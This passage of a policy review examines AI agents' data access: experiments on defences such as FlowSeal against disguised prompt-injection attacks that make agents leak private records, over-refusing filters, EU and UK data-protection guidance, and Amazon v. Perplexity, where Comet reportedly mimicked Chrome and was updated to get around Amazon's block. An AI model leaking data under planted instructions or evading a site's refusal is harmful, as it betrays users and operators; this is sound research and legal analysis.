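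Moving the decision to a separate program is not enough by itself. The screening model also ran outside the agent, but leakage was still 62.2 percent and the model stopped most of the harmless work. Unlike FlowSeal's checker, it did not have the protected records to compare with each message. FlowSeal also depended on its checker. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, leakage stayed low but the assistant completed no harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed all such messages, leakage rose to 24.9 percent.

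The software guarantees that the check takes place, but a language model still gives the verdict, though on a narrower question. This helps explain why FlowSeal worked about equally well with three different agent models, leaking between 0.5 and 1.9 percent, while the fixed-step procedure leaked between 52 and 62 percent. A legislator could therefore require such a check without specifying which models a deployer may use or testing each new one first.

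Shim and colleagues also tried a different disguised attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts connected through MCP. Under an existing defence, in which a model advises the agent but cannot stop it, 34.7 percent of the private items leaked, compared with none under FlowSeal. The test was small and counted a leak only if the private fact appeared word for word. In the simulations, FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from about 9 to 11 cents and the running time by 37 percent.

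### Who has to write the policy

Thornton and colleagues tested their filter, Privacy Conductor, on an invented clinic with 24 people and 105 documents, which gives 2,520 possible requests. They labeled the documents themselves. The filter permitted 259 requests and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This confirms only that they built the filter correctly, since it just applies the labels. Hospitals hold far too many documents for a committee to label by hand, so a deployer may be tempted to let a model do it.

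Six models, one of them in two settings, then wrote the labels for another run of the same filter. The models were fairly good at describing documents, and chose the right sensitivity level for 78 to 86 percent of them. They were much worse at listing which roles may read each document, and got the list exactly right for 23 to 80 percent. As a result, the filter wrongly released documents in 9 to 64 cases and wrongly refused them in 26 to 100. GPT-5.4 caused the fewest wrongful releases but also the most wrongful refusals, 39 percent of the requests that the clinic's policy allowed.

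When the models labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Taking a majority vote over the five attempts did not reliably help. Thornton and colleagues explain that a document does not contain enough information to determine the right label. A blood test is recognizably medical, for example, but it does not show whether this clinic lets billing staff see it. A single annotator produced the study's own labels, so some apparent errors may be cases on which two hospital managers would also disagree. The finding that the models contradicted themselves does not depend on those labels.

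The models also judged 214 information flows from American court cases on health privacy. The best model matched the court-based answer for 87.8 percent of the flows. But the law prohibited only 20 of the flows, and the model allowed 11 of those.

Thornton and colleagues recommend that a model draft the descriptive parts of a label and that an accountable person approve the list of readers, but they have not tested this. Deployers can also save work by using records they already keep. FlowSeal can take its labels from email senders and document permissions, and the audience-based memory takes them from the list of people in a conversation. These sources show who owns a record or who has already seen it, but deciding whether a new recipient should have it still requires a statute, a manager or the person concerned.

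An access rule should therefore require a filter, name the person who approves the policy, and require the deployer to keep the labels accurate. Liu and colleagues report that one kind of search system became vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of its documents carried wrong labels. A regulator who inspected only the software would miss a bad policy or wrong labels.

### How far to trust the scores

Language models wrote most of the material in these experiments and also scored the results. GPT-5.2 wrote the facts and scenarios in CI-Work and scored the answers. GPT-5.4 did much the same for AgentCIScope, as did Google's Gemini models for PrivacyBench. If a model is wrong about what is private, it may build the error into the task and then miss it when scoring.

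To check the scoring models, the researchers compared their judgments with people's. In CI-Work, people agreed with the scoring model on 83 to 91 percent of the items they checked. For AgentCIScope, human judgments on 50 tasks matched 94 percent of the benchmark's choices about which facts were private. Some disagreements concerned the norm itself, such as whether a hotel may learn a guest's personal preferences. Human judgments about whether the agent had leaked anything matched the scoring model's in 92 percent of the tasks. Scoring of this quality can distinguish an agent that leaks on a third of tasks from one that leaks on nine-tenths, but not two agents whose rates differ by a few points. It would also be too imprecise to confirm a rate as low as FlowSeal's 0.5 percent, although two other scoring models gave similar figures, 1.0 and 0.8 percent.

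The choice of tests is a greater concern. Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 108 reported that their method improved protection, and in nearly all of those, the researchers tested their own defence. Only 11 papers let an attacker adapt over several questions. FlowSeal's best results also come from attacks its own designers invented. Outsiders have not yet shown how well it withstands attacks aimed at its checker.

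A system can also score well on a test that measures the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that deletes any passage copied from a protected document. It eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who asked three questions and adapted to the replies still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts. The filter would therefore have satisfied a regulator who required only proof that a system does not reproduce text from its sources.

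Limits on reading are easier to verify than limits on sending. An inspector can test a permission filter exactly by comparing the identifiers of the documents that reached the model with the list of documents the user may see. Sibo Liu used this method to count forbidden facts in 200,000 inputs without relying on a model's judgment. Testing a limit on messages requires somebody to decide whether a paraphrase or a hint reveals a secret. An inspector could also compare identifiers in a real insurer's logs, without simulating an office, provided the insurer records what the model received.

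## What data protection and AI law require of corpora and tools

A European insurer has legal duties about who may read a claims file, and the same duties apply when an AI assistant reads it. Most come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers nearly all organised handling of information about identifiable people. The GDPR does not mention retrieval or agents. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and some on processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. The insurer is a controller, and a company that hosts its assistant would normally be a processor.

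The EU's AI Act is also binding and adds duties for certain models and systems, though many of these duties do not apply yet. Data protection authorities publish guidance on how they interpret the GDPR. This guidance creates no new duties, and a court may disagree with it. But the authorities can fine organisations or order them to change their practices, so a deployer takes a risk by ignoring the guidance.

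### Duties over a retrieval corpus

In its October 2025 guidance, the Datenschutzkonferenz goes through the GDPR's principles and compares what a deployer can do in the corpus with what remains difficult in the model.

| Principle | What the deployer can do in the corpus | What remains difficult in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct or replace outdated documents | The model may prefer facts from its training when the documents contradict them |
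| Transparency | Record which chunks went into each prompt | Nobody can trace how the model turned them into an answer |
| Confidentiality | Limit each role to certain parts of the database | Every user draws on the whole model |
| Purpose limitation | Keep data for different purposes apart | Retrieved data may combine with personal data in the weights |
| Minimisation and storage limits | Leave out unnecessary data and delete the rest on schedule | The model holds as much personal data as before |
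| Individual rights | Disclose, correct or delete a person's data on request | Largely unsolved |

Because of this contrast, the German authorities accept highly sensitive data in a corpus. A deployer that meets the GDPR's other conditions may include even health records and criminal convictions, because they do not stay in the model unless somebody trains it on them. The deployer might also be able to use a smaller model on its own machines, since the corpus supplies the facts. A smaller model may have memorised fewer people's details, and running it locally means the deployer need not send personal data to an outside provider.

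In return, the deployer must maintain the corpus by regularly checking that the documents are current and complete, and by removing or anonymising personal data that the system does not need. The BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a note from the commissioner who supervises Bavaria's public bodies, adds that Word and PDF files usually carry their authors' names in hidden metadata. A folder of policy wordings can therefore contain personal data even if it mentions no customer. The commissioner also regards the vectors as personal data in most cases, because a similarity search can reveal what the original text was about. If the insurer deletes a claims note, it probably has to delete the note's vector too.

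Separating purposes requires work from staff as well as software. Employees must take on the role that matches their purpose before they ask a question, so an officer who both settles claims and investigates fraud would have to switch between roles. This makes the officer state a purpose, though not necessarily the true one. The insurer must also consider whether converting old notes into vectors is still compatible with settling claims, the purpose for which staff wrote them, because searching by meaning makes the notes useful for much else.

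The guidance is strictest about web search. A controller that connects outside sources must make sure that they are accurate, suited to the task and lawful for it to use. In the authorities' view, web search regularly fails these requirements. The hospital assistant's search could return a page about somebody else with the patient's name, which is a separate problem from the details it sends out. Read strictly, the guidance would rule out web search in many assistants, at least for questions about people, because a deployer cannot check pages before it knows which ones the search will return.

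A well-kept corpus also does not correct faults in the model. Suppose a claimant's name appears in old news reports of a fraud trial, and the model learned those reports in training. When the assistant summarises her claim, it may describe her account as doubtful without mentioning the trial. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that such a link between retrieved data and data in the weights can violate purpose limitation and may be invisible in the output. Deployers usually do not know whose data a model contains, so the authorities expect them to look for effective countermeasures when they design the system. The insurer could test a sample of claimants with retrieval off, but a good result would not rule out the problem for other claimants.

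Adding a corpus does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful, but it may reduce some of the risks of using one. The insurer needs a legal basis for processing personal data. One common basis, legitimate interests, applies only if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the insurer's. If a system fails that test without retrieval, the German authorities allow the deployer to examine whether retrieval would change the result. Only safeguards beyond the deployer's existing legal duties count. Deleting outdated notes would not help the insurer, because the GDPR already requires it.

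The guidance is written for a system that one controller runs entirely on its own machines and that searches a vector database. It does not cover queries to outside services or conventional databases. The GDPR still applies when the assistant looks up the status of claim 4471, but the insurer has to use other guidance for this kind of tool.

### Whether a model itself contains personal data

European authorities have disagreed since 2024 about how far the GDPR applies to model weights. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and produces weights that express relations among them, so on this view the weights are not a record about anyone. The commissioner thought attacks to recover training text would often take disproportionate effort.

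If this is right, merely storing a model is not processing under the GDPR. People can demand access, correction or deletion for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. A deployer may also lawfully use a model whose developer broke the law in training it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in December 2024. It concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use.

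Under this test, the answer depends on what people can extract from the weights, which experiments can help to establish. Researchers extracted training text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which is evidence against the Hamburg thesis for those models. It does not settle whether the thesis holds for a small model whose developer removed names before training.

The Board also considered models that were trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data and another company deploys it, that company should appropriately assess how the developer obtained the data, including whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not affect later use. The Board therefore reaches Hamburg's conclusion for some models, but only after somebody has shown that they are anonymous.

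In 2025 the German authorities left open the dispute over whether models themselves contain personal data. They wrote that people have rights over prompts, outputs, documents and the vector database in either case. But their warning about links between the corpus and the weights makes sense only if some models do contain personal data. The Bavarian commissioner allows for models that contain it and models that don't, and notes that a public body can connect a corpus of personal data to an anonymous model.

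The EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* may complicate the question of whether model weights are personal data. The Court held that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people but not for a recipient that cannot. By analogy, the same weights might be personal data for a developer that holds the training text but not for a hospital that has no realistic way to extract it. The case did not concern AI models, and courts may not accept the analogy.

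Britain's regulator published its expectations for developers of generative models on 8 October 2026. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, compares them with the European Board's position and finds broad agreement, with differences over documentation and the treatment of especially sensitive data. According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents*, the regulator accepts that it is still unclear how people can have their details removed from a model already trained on them.

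Corpus rules have a practical advantage over rules on model weights. An authority may have to prove that someone could extract personal data from a set of weights before it can enforce the GDPR against them, but it needs no such proof for a claims file, because the file names the claimant.

### Guidance on agents and their tools

Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), covers the tools that the German guidance omits. Its guide for controllers and processors, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), lists measures that include policies on which of the organisation's information an agent may reach, whitelists of outside services, and checks on what the agent passes to a tool and what the tool returns. A person would have to supervise the use of tools that could have serious effects. A tool gateway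 could carry out most of these measures.

The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, interprets the Spanish guidance to mean that calling an outside tool may amount to a disclosure. For example, if the insurer's assistant gives a claimant's address to a repair firm's booking service, the insurer has disclosed the address and needs to know whether the firm is acting as its processor or as a separate controller. A&O Shearman notes in *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) that the controller has to design and document these data flows. This is harder when agents choose their own tools, because a controller cannot document a recipient it did not foresee. A whitelist solves that problem by fixing the possible recipients in advance.

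The February guide does not cover private use, but *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, which the AEPD published on 27 October 2026, offers ten points for individual users. It advises people to give an agent access to one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, to let it read data but require approval before it changes or deletes anything, and to avoid standing permission for actions such as sending or paying. It also warns that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and disconnecting an application have different effects. Information the agent has passed to a shop or booking site stays there until the user asks that company to remove it.

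The agency's advice on hidden instructions is particularly relevant to access rules. Because no measure eliminates the danger, the agency recommends limiting what a deceived agent could do. It advises users to avoid tasks that combine content from strangers, access to private information and the power to act for the user. A request to summarise new emails and reply to all of them combines all three. If a user needs such a task done, the agent should ask for confirmation before any outward action.

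The AEPD adds that users can guide an agent by writing limits into a request, but that these limits do not replace permissions and confirmations. The FlowSeal experiments support this. Confirmations can also fail if users approve without reading, and the agency tells users to read what they approve and not to press "approve all" just to stop the questions.

These ten points are not binding. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so somebody who connects a private mailbox to an agent may have no GDPR duties to the friends whose messages it contains. The AEPD nevertheless tells users that their own permission does not entitle them to use other people's information freely. The GDPR still applies to companies that provide agents and to employers whose staff use them. Hennis (2026) points out in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* that the guide tells employees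 to use only assistants that their organisation has authorised and never to connect work email or documents to a personal AI account. That would prohibit an insurance officer from pasting a restricted file into a public chatbot, although the insurer may find this hard to detect.

Britain has raised questions about agents that it has not yet answered. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), its data protection regulator, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". Heaton reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, added in October that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

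That month the ICO published a call for evidence on agents. Its six themes include security, logging and the identity of the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO will use the responses to inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Breaking such a code would not by itself be unlawful, but courts and the regulator would have to take the code into account where relevant.

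The questions suggest what the code may cover. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they address topics including session separation, identifiers for agents and tamper-evident logs. A code that required such logs for retrieval would go beyond what the vendors in Ansari's survey offered in May 2026. In the meantime, the ICO is applying existing law. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, examines how that law applies to agents in online advertising and describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

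### How the AI Act divides responsibility for tools

The GDPR protects people's data whatever the technology, while the AI Act regulates AI models and systems as products. The AI Act does not list which tools an agent may or may not call. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act divides responsibility among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer.

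Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. For private insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. An assistant that answers officers' questions about burst water heaters is not on the list, even though it searches customers' files.

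A general-purpose office agent is harder to classify because its provider may not know how customers will use it. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such an agent is high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer is not enough if its other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the clarification because a provider might otherwise avoid the rules by describing its product as something else.

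The table shows the main duties if the insurer used an agent to price health policies.

| Party | Who it is in the example | Duties that affect tools | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The company that trained the model | Assess and reduce the model's most serious risks | Now |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The company that sells the pricing agent | Manage risks throughout the system's life, make it robust and secure, and allow for logging and human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
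| Deployer of a high-risk system | The insurer | Follow the provider's instructions, supervise the system, keep its logs and use suitable input data | From 2 December 2027 |

In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for AI built into regulated products will apply later than the rest, from 2 August 2028.

Of the model provider's duties, those in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI come closest to covering tools. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Signatories must test what a model can do in practice, including as part of a larger system with tools. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The safeguards they may adopt include access controls. An agent that emails one claimant's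 file to another would not normally fall under any of the four risks, so the duty to prevent this comes mainly from the GDPR.

Gardhouse and colleagues identify a mismatch between knowledge and responsibility. A model provider has the most technical expertise but cannot foresee every danger that arises when others connect the model to particular tools. System providers and deployers know the setting but depend on the model provider to learn the model's limits. The researchers think some protections still belong with the model provider. For example, preventing the reproduction of sensitive training data is more reliable when done in the model itself than in every product built on it. They also find that the Act does not adequately protect contextual integrity when one agent works across a person's private and professional life.

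The 2026 amendments address part of this problem. If the insurer adapted a general office assistant to price health policies, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk use. A cautious provider therefore has a strong reason to include such a clause, and an insurer that ignored it would have to meet the high-risk requirements without that assistance.

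### Whether provenance laws reach the corpus

A deployer could meet its duties more easily if it knew where its data came from and on what terms it may use the data. The best-known laws on data provenance concern training data. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-weight models, to publish a summary of the content used for training. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

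In the European Commission's template for the summary, providers list the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped internet domains, state whether they licensed private data, and give information on user data and synthetic data. The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It excludes material that a model only reads while it runs, as in retrieval-augmented generation, unless the model learns from it. The insurer's claims notes would therefore appear in a summary only if somebody trained a model on them.

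California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a description of their training data on their websites. They must give the sources or owners of the datasets and say whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted works, and whether they bought or licensed them. The law applies to systems and services as well as models, and anyone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer. But it defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, and does not mention retrieval, so a company that adds a search index without changing the model would probably not have to describe the index.

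A hospital could not use either law to find out which hazardous facts remain in a model's weights. A list of scraped domains might include a large archive of biology papers without showing whether the developer had filtered out those on enhancing viruses. The summaries are more useful to authors and publishers who want to know whether a developer used their work.

The GDPR already requires controllers to account for the source of personal data in a corpus. A controller that obtains a person's data from someone else must normally tell that person the source, and must provide any information it has about the source if the person asks. The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore advises against using documents of unknown origin.

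The AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data to include data that a system acquires directly and uses to produce its output, which seems to cover retrieved passages. This duty concerns the quality of the documents, not their origin. If an assistant is not high-risk and searches a corpus of scientific papers whose only personal data is the authors' names, these duties would apply only to the names. Its operator might still face copyright claims, which have already reached the courts.

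### What authorities have enforced

Enforcement has so far lagged behind the guidance. The ICO's most visible result came in October 2026, by which time ten large developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed their practices or promised to after the regulator examined how they handle personal data. Heaton reports that they committed to explaining training more clearly and giving people better ways to exercise their rights. The ICO has said it will check whether they keep these promises. The changes concern models more than corpora, and the regulator obtained them without announcing a fine.

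The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) has acted against deployers. In September 2026 it warned a company that was considering an AI tool to screen job applicants' CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). In October it warned two town councils about plans for video surveillance with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). Under the GDPR, an authority can issue such a warning when a planned use of personal data is likely to break the law. A warning carries no fine, but it reaches the deployer before the system has harmed anyone. None of the three warnings concerned an organisation that had let an assistant retrieve the wrong person's file, so they do not show how an authority would prove that kind of breach.

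The two approaches also differ in scale. The ICO could reach much of the market for large models by dealing with ten companies. The AEPD dealt with one company and two councils, and each warning concerned a particular project. Rules on corpora and tools require project-by-project work like the AEPD's, because every insurer and hospital arranges its documents and permissions differently.

An authority that investigates a deployer will also need records. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, but it does not expressly require them to log every passage that a model receives. From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which would help an inspector reconstruct what an agent did. This duty will probably not cover the insurer's household claims assistant.

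## Court cases on who may refuse an AI system access

Companies as well as regulators can try to enforce limits on access. A website's operator can sue the maker of an AI system that accesses the site without permission, and a publisher can sue over articles that a system retrieves and repeats. Most of these cases are recent, but search engines offer an older comparison. Since 2014, people in the EU have had a right to get certain results about themselves removed from a search engine's index, while the original page stays online.

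### How Comet reached customers' Amazon accounts

The leading case on agents is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the AI search company Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in July 2025, first to subscribers paying $200 a month and from October to everyone. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find products and buy them. The law firm WSGR sets out how it works, following the appeals court's description:

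1. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
3. The servers reply with the next operation to perform on the page.
4. The Assistant performs it in the browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

According to PPC Land, Perplexity told the appeals court that the Assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account by itself and needs the user's approval for a purchase. But once the user has logged in, the Assistant works inside the account. The technology blog Educated Guesswork explains that a browser agent can make purchases only by acting as the user, which requires the user to trust it a great deal.

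Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's note on the case. A browser normally identifies itself to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish Comet from a human customer because Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) wrote that it had introduced a technical block and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet to get around it. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

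### The March injunction

Amazon relied chiefly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, which allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The main dispute in the district court was about authorisation. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly revoked a company's permission. Amazon met the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its employees had spent on tools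 to detect and block Comet.

On 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that depends partly on who is likely to win at trial. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in password-protected accounts and required the company to destroy the customer data it had obtained that way. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond.

The order never took effect. Judge Chesney had delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then paused it during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

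### Why the appeals court held that the user did the accessing

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. The panel began its analysis with access instead of authorisation, and took access to mean entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's. Amazon's expert had conceded this in the district court, according to Perplexity's brief.

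The panel then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to gain entry. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read to mean a person. They held that the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The panel therefore did not need to decide whether a customer's permission could override Amazon's refusal.

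The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity enter. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that it and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but the panel held that it still concerns the person who accesses a system or causes the access.

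Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, explains how the panel dealt with earlier cases. In *Power Ventures*, the company had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the court had assumed without much analysis that this was access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension had passively collected data that a website had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but neither company's servers had direct contact with the website.

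The panel thought the other considerations would favour Perplexity even if Amazon's legal claims had been stronger. Amazon's evidence of harm included the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

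This reasoning gives too much weight to which computer sends the request. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers actively direct the Assistant's actions in password-protected areas. If Perplexity moved the browser from the customer's laptop to its own data centre, the customer might notice little difference, but the legal result could change. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk under the CFAA by changing how its agent connects, without limiting what the agent can do.

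### What the ruling left open

The panel limited its decision to access under the two computer-crime laws and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result might differ for a more autonomous agent or one whose maker contacts the website directly. The panel also left open tort claims, which are civil claims for wrongs such as interfering with someone's property.

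A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms are a contract with Amazon's customers, and Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity is not a party to them, according to Perplexity's brief. A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that if anyone broke the terms, the customers did. Amazon could close their accounts or sue them, but a retailer has little reason to do either.

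A website owner can still win a contract claim when the company behind the software has accepted the site's terms. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access without authorisation under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended in 2022 with a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

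Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, offers another comparison in his comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case on several legal theories against RMG, which Goldman understands to have supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. RMG also helped while the software ran, for example by relaying purchase requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman thinks courts may now examine how much a supplier does for its users, and treat the supplier as the actor if it does too much, though nobody has defined how much that is. He expects inconsistent results and high legal costs.

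### What has happened since August

According to FindLaw (2026), Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. On 10 September the court left the panel's ruling in place. The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the servers communicate, because the August ruling rests on the facts then before the court.

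On 20 September, without waiting for a judgment, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's new AI assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who used Muse saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because the agent uses them from secure storage. According to a headline from TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

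The Muse block shows that a website can sometimes enforce a refusal without going to court, while the Comet block reportedly lasted less than a day. Neither case shows how long such blocks usually last. Amazon has engineers to detect agents and money to sue their makers, which a small database operator may lack.

### What an access rule would have to define

If a law prohibited AI systems from "accessing" a database without permission, courts would have to answer the question that divided the judges in Amazon's case. Suppose the insurer's assistant looks up claim 4471 in another company's records. The claims officer requested the information, the insurer runs the assistant, and a hosting company may own the server that sends the query. The model wrote the query, and its developer may not know the insurer exists.

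The officer might count as the one who accessed the records, by analogy with the August ruling, even though she never saw the query. But the hosting company's server would contact the database directly, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule on that arrangement. Many tools connected through MCP would raise the same uncertainty, because the application that calls a remote tool can run on a company's server.

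Making users responsible would be the hardest version to enforce because there are far more users than suppliers. Goldman warns that people could accidentally incur serious liability if they had to check their permission to use every service they visit. The law firm Bristows says customers may also have very little recourse under their agreements with AI suppliers when an agent goes wrong.

A legislator could avoid the problem by placing the duty on whoever operates the agent, regardless of which computer sends the request. Agents would also need to identify themselves, because otherwise the database operator could not tell which requests the rule covered, as Amazon found when Comet presented itself as Chrome. A law that gives database operators a right to refuse access must also specify whether they can refuse an agent that a customer has authorised to use the customer's own account. The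 district court thought Amazon could, and the appeals court did not need to decide.

### Copyright in retrieved text

Publishers can also object to retrieval on copyright grounds, which concern copying rather than entry. RAG can involve copying at every step, from indexing an article to repeating passages in the answer. Users may never see text that a developer copied for training, but retrieval often gives an article's substance to someone who might otherwise have visited the publisher's website.

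The usual defence to a copyright claim in the United States is fair use. It depends partly on whether the copier uses the work for a new purpose and whether the copy competes with the original. The US Copyright Office considered retrieval separately from training in the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025. It thought retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) was less likely to serve a new purpose when a system summarises or abridges retrieved works, such as news articles, instead of linking to them. Courts may consider the Office's analysis but do not have to follow it.

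In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, filed in New York in February 2025, a group of news publishers sued the AI company Cohere over both training and retrieval. They alleged that its system copied articles word for word, produced summaries that replaced the originals, and sometimes invented articles under their names. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claims about summaries, Cohere's responsibility for infringement by users, and trademarks. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so her decision means that a summary can infringe copyright if it follows the original's expression closely enough. She did not decide whether Cohere's summaries infringed or whether fair use would protect them.

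The European case, *Like Company v. Google*, began when a Hungarian publisher objected to a chatbot's summary of one of its articles. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether training reproduces protected works, whether the EU's exception for text and data mining covers training, and whether showing text partly identical to an article communicates it to the public. The Hungarian court also asked whether it matters that the model composes its answers by predicting words. Composing answers this way could make it harder to distinguish retrieved text from text memorized in training, because a publisher sees the same sentence in either case.

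Another of the Hungarian court's questions resembles the one in Amazon's case. The court asked whether a chatbot's provider makes the copy when a user's request refers to a particular article and the chatbot then displays part of it. The answer need not be the same in both legal systems. A court could find that a user accessed a website but that the provider copied the article.

Copyright is a limited way to control access because it protects an author's expression but not the facts. A publisher may be able to stop an assistant from reproducing a report on a trial, but not from stating the verdict in new words. The hospital in the earlier example is concerned that a reader might learn a method for enhancing a virus. Copyright would give the hospital little protection because the method would be just as dangerous in different words.

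### What search delisting shows about regulating an index

The EU has regulated search indexes separately from their sources since the Court of Justice decided *Google Spain* on 13 May 2014. In 1998, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* published notices that Mario Costeja González's property would be auctioned to recover social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still returned links to them. Spain's data protection authority ordered Google to remove the links, but refused to order the removal of the notices themselves because the newspaper had published them lawfully.

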